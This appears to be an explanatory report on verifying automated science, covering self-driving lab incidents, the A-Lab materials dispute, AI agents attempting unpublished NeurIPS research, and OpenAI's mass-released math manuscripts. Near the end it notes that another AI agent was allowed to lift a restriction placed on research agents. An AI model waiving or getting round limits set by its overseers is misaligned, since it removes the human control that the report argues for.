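Reports of accidents and near misses can show where the limits are wrong. *Safe-SDL* lists incidents in self-driving laboratories, including overheating under AI-recommended conditions, robot collisions, misidentified materials and biology experiments that compromised containment. It gives no rates for these incidents, so the list helps designers decide what to guard against but does not show how dangerous the laboratories are.

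In another case it describes, an AI-directed system made an unwanted chemical with the same mass as the intended product. The instrument could not tell them apart, so the system continued with the next steps. The run produced a useless mixture but caused no immediate harm. A supervisor watching the same instrument would have seen nothing wrong, which is a good reason to use a second type of measurement before a hazardous step.

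Sharing reports quickly would help a programme as large as the Genesis Mission. If one laboratory finds that a unit error can get past its software, others using the same software could add a rule to catch it that week. A useful report would include what the agent requested, which check failed, how someone noticed and what the team changed. The programme could remove commercial details before sharing it.

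Good records can also justify giving a workflow more freedom. *Safe-SDL* suggests that a system should typically complete hundreds of operations without an incident before it moves from constant human monitoring to independent work within strict limits. After an incident, it would return to closer supervision until the team had found and fixed the cause.

A few hundred runs without an incident are limited evidence of safety. If a system completes 300 such runs, its manager can be 95% confident that the true incident rate is below about 1%. At a rate just under 1%, 36,000 runs could still produce more than 300 incidents. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without an incident, under similar conditions.

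An automated system's freedom should depend more on how severe an accident could be than on how many runs it has completed without one. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* recommends matching an agent's freedom to the cost, risk and reversibility of its actions. A manager might reasonably let a system mix food dyes overnight after 300 clean runs, since the worst likely result is a ruined batch. The same record would not be enough to remove the person who approves each run in work with a dangerous virus.

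## Checking the results of fast automated research

An automated experiment can stay within every safety limit and still produce a wrong result. Supervisors decide whether an experiment may start or continue. Verifying its findings is a separate job, and much of it happens after the robots have finished.

Checking that an experiment is safe requires different evidence from checking its result. A safety reviewer can approve a furnace run by looking at the temperature and the ingredients. To find out whether the furnace made a new material, a chemist has to examine the product and rule out other explanations for the measurements.

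Critics argue that automation speeds up the production of findings much more than their verification:

1. AI agents and robots can produce findings faster than scientists can check them.
2. Some unchecked findings are false.
3. Researchers and AI systems build on findings before anyone has checked them.
4. Therefore, false findings spread and make later research less reliable.

Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, support developing AI scientists but share this concern. They warn that false outputs can enter the literature, where other researchers reuse them and developers train new models on them. In a closed loop, an error can spread before anyone publishes it.

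### How a good test can produce mostly false discoveries

Suppose an AI model proposes 1,000 battery materials, of which 50 (5%) work. An automated test detects 90% of the materials that work (its sensitivity) and rejects 95% of those that do not (its specificity).

The test will pass 45 of the 50 good materials and about 48 of the 950 bad ones. Only 49% of the materials that pass will be good, even though the test classifies about 95% of all the candidates correctly. If the next round of experiments builds on every material that passed, about half of the work will be based on bad materials.

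A second, independent test of equal quality would pass about 41 of the 45 materials that work and only two of the 48 that don't, raising the share of real discoveries to about 94%. The team would need only 93 extra tests, but it would lose four or five more materials that work.

The second test helps this much only if its mistakes have different causes from the first test's. If half of the false positives came from a contaminated chemical that both tests used, those 24 or so materials would pass again, and the share of real discoveries would be about 62%.

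The quality of the candidates also matters. If only 1% of the 1,000 materials worked, just 15% of those that passed the first test would actually work. A chemist who can test 50 materials a year will choose the most promising ones, while a robot makes it easy to test weak candidates too. Automation can therefore lower the share of true findings even if each test is as accurate as before.

### The A-Lab's new materials

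In November 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a self-driving laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. The A-Lab is at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a DOE site. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and machine learning models identified the products from their X-ray patterns.

In a rebuttal published in *PRX Energy* in March 2024, Leeman and colleagues examined the A-Lab's reported products and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They found that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with a less orderly structure than the A-Lab team had predicted.

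The predictions gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal. In a real crystal, two similar metals can share the same positions at random, and chemists had often already described the disordered version. Leeman and colleagues concluded that automated analysis of X-ray patterns was not yet reliable enough to tell the ordered and disordered versions apart.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that people could analyse the samples better. The dispute was about which compounds were in the powders the robots made. The X-ray analysis used to identify the compounds also determined whether the software tried another recipe, so a wrong identification could end a search too early.

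Running the analysis again with the same software would probably have repeated the mistakes. A chemist who knew the disordered compounds could have caught many of these errors. The tools date from 2023 and may well have improved, but their results still need a second check that does not share the first one's assumptions.

### Agents that could do the engineering

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data that differ from what it can handle.

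The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, could not look up the answers because the original papers were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credits. The original authors then graded the agents' papers on the conference's six-point scale, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments. They also proposed ideas similar to the original researchers' starting ideas, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

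The other agent tried a few ways of using the model's internal signals, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The error is the opposite of the A-Lab's, because a weak test turned a possible discovery into a false negative.

Finding the faults was easier than getting the agents to fix them. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers recognised good research, because those reviewers might have rejected any paper.

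The study covered only two research questions, so it provides little evidence of how often agents fail. It is better evidence that working code and hundreds of completed experiments do not guarantee a sound finding. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred approaches to the questions. Another run on one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, which makes it less likely that they came from one model or its software. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the scores may already be out of date.

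### Hundreds of proofs at once

OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026, all generated by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that they covered 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

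Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge, OpenAI had formalised the main result in 300 of 719 manuscripts, or about 42%.

The total had fallen from 722 to 719 because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and that the other two depended on the same construction. This is a small example of the spread of errors that critics fear, although OpenAI stopped it within a day.

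Another 14 manuscripts needed repairs. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) consider this normal for research at this level. Withdrawals and repairs together affected 17 manuscripts, or 2.4%. Mathematicians had examined only some of the work by then, so this figure is not an error rate.

OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the work without a Lean proof.

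Checking the 419 manuscripts without a formal proof would take one specialist about nine years of full-time work if each took a week. Poor writing adds to the time. Melissa Lee of Monash University described a colleague who could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

OpenAI had been able to do more of the checking itself when it published fewer results. In August 2026 it released ten results, all formalised in Lean, and took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

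Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement is the one mathematicians care about. For example, they may want to know whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone mistakenly writes "some even number" in the formal version, Lean will accept a proof that gives a single example, such as 8 = 3 + 5.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found such a mismatch in an earlier OpenAI result, on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluids. The Lean code did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the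 original problems.

Comparing statements is still much quicker than checking proofs. If each comparison takes two hours, a specialist could do all 300 in 600 hours, or 15 working weeks.

OpenAI has also held back a result, a claimed 1,147-page proof about Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before it is released. This keeps others from building on a mistake, but it also prevents anyone outside the committee from checking the proof.

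Mathematics is unusually well suited to automated checking, yet more than half of the manuscripts had no formal proof. Lean cannot detect a contaminated sample or a faulty sensor, so laboratories have to rely on repeated measurements and expert judgement.

### What doubling productivity would mean

If DOE judged its goal of doubling scientific productivity by counting published results, a release like the 722 manuscripts would look like an enormous gain, but the size of that gain would depend on what was counted. The manuscripts contain 372 families of results, and Leech and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's own account, only 63% of those problems are fully solved. The count could therefore be 722, 372 or about 234, even before anyone has checked for errors.

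Output can also grow while productivity stays the same. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million to produce 100 findings, of which 80 are sound. After automation, it spends $15 million to produce 300 findings, of which 120 are sound. Its output has tripled, but each sound finding still costs $125,000. If other laboratories paid to discover which 180 were wrong, the total cost of each sound finding has risen.

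Darío Gil's measures of success concern the mission's tools, while the Institute for Progress wants DOE to choose fewer than 26 priorities and set measurable targets, such as reductions in electricity prices or the cost of nuclear cleanup. The institute also pointed out that the 21 priority areas in DOE's funding call only partly matched the 26 challenges. A project could therefore meet the call's criteria for success and still contribute little to a published goal.

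Each possible measure has a weakness:

| Measure | What it tells DOE | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, datasets or designs per dollar | How much teams produce | A team can divide one finding into several papers |
| Time per experiment | How fast the laboratory works | Checking may take longer than the time saved |
| Confirmed findings per dollar | How much reliable knowledge the money buys | Teams may choose easy questions |
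| Practical results, such as the cost of running a reactor | Whether the public benefits | Results take years and have other causes |

Confirmed findings per dollar is the best of these measures for judging projects within a few years, if DOE compares projects in the same field. A confirmed battery material and a confirmed result in cosmology are too different to add together. For the ten-year goal, DOE also needs to measure practical results, and it needs to record the starting values now.

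Quick judgements of quality have also become less reliable. The newsletter *Five Things (May 23, 2026)* describes a study of 264,125 papers in which good writing no longer indicated good science when the writers had used a language model. It also describes a study of 41.3 million papers, which concluded that AI seems to lead researchers towards the same solutions to known problems. A programme could therefore produce more papers while exploring fewer ideas.

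### Automation as a way to check

Supporters of automated research reasonably answer critics that the same machines can check results. A robot can repeat an experiment overnight, and software can record every failure, including those a busy scientist would not write up. Jimenez and colleagues argue that groups of AI agents could expand science's capacity to verify findings, with some agents proposing explanations and others criticising and testing them.

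Some evidence supports this. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues supplied code to reproduce every result in their papers. When a repeat test seemed to overturn one agent's finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error in them. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data.

AI reviewers are also useful, within limits. *Five Things* describes a study in which 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviewers raised more significant points, but more of their points were wrong. They were good at checking methods and code but poor at judging how a paper fitted into its field. The A-Lab's software similarly lacked knowledge of its field when it treated known compounds as new.

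Repeating an experiment on the same machine also has limited value. If a robot's pipette delivers 10% too much liquid, a hundred repeats will agree and all be wrong. Likewise, rerunning an agent's code on the same data checks the calculation but not whether the data can answer the question.

Checking can become cheaper, but it may not keep pace with new results by itself, because scientists and companies usually gain more from announcing a discovery than from confirming somebody else's. A funder has to pay for the checks and make them count towards a team's success.

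### Options for managers

A verification budget is the part of an award set aside for checking results. The manager should estimate it from the number of positives the team expects. In the battery example, if the first test costs $100 per material, screening all 1,000 costs $100,000. If an independent test costs $2,000 per material, retesting the 93 that pass costs $186,000, nearly twice as much. A team that budgets only for screening would have no money left for retesting.

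A team that cannot confirm every result should start with those that others will use. One of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew supported the other two, so checking it first would have protected all three. The remaining results can stay in the dataset, labelled "unconfirmed", but the programme should keep them out of training data for new models until someone has tested them.

Success criteria work best when the team writes them down before it sees the results. For a new material, the criteria could state how pure the sample must be, which known compounds the team must rule out and who will decide. This prevents the team from changing the definition of "new" after a disappointing run. The criteria should also state how much evidence an agent needs before it abandons an idea.

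The agent should not be able to waive these rules. Kirgis and colleagues told their two agents not to start writing for the first 48 hours, but let another AI agent lift the restriction if it judged the exploration sufficient. Both still committed to an approach too early. A named scientist could instead decide when to lift such a restriction, at the same hold point where a safety reviewer looks at the next round.

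In an independent replication, a different team repeats the main finding with its own materials, equipment and analysis. Replicating each of the Genesis Mission's 297 first-year projects once, at an assumed $50,000 each, would cost about $14.9 million, or about 5% of the $293 million in DOE's March 2026 call. Some findings would cost far more to repeat, and a simulation might cost much less, so the manager should hold the money in a common fund.

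The original team should help with practical questions, since an honest attempt to replicate a result can fail because of a missing detail, but it should not choose the replicators or decide whether they succeeded. If an AI model did the research, the replicators may also need access to the model. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat claims about how OpenAI's model solved math problems as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. A manager could require a team to give replicators access to the model version, prompts and data, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

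Publishing failures lets others calculate how often a method works. OpenAI disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems. It had disclosed less in August, when Willison (2026) noted that it had not said how many attempts had failed. Sutherland wants the company to name the unsolved problems too. Someone planning to spend two years on one of them would benefit from knowing that the model had failed to solve it.

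A negative result is useful only if the test was likely to detect a real effect. If the battery test had detected only 30% of the 50 materials that work, the other 35 would have been listed as failures, and other laboratories might have stopped studying them. Each entry should therefore state how large an effect the test could have detected and how many samples the team used. Programme managers could link these entries to the public project register.

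Corrections have to reach everyone who used a result. OpenAI records corrections as new versions and keeps the old versions public, which helps readers who return to the page. The Genesis platform could do more, because it already tracks who uses it. If it also recorded which datasets and models depended on each finding, it could notify every affected team when a finding was withdrawn and pause any automated workflow still using the false result.
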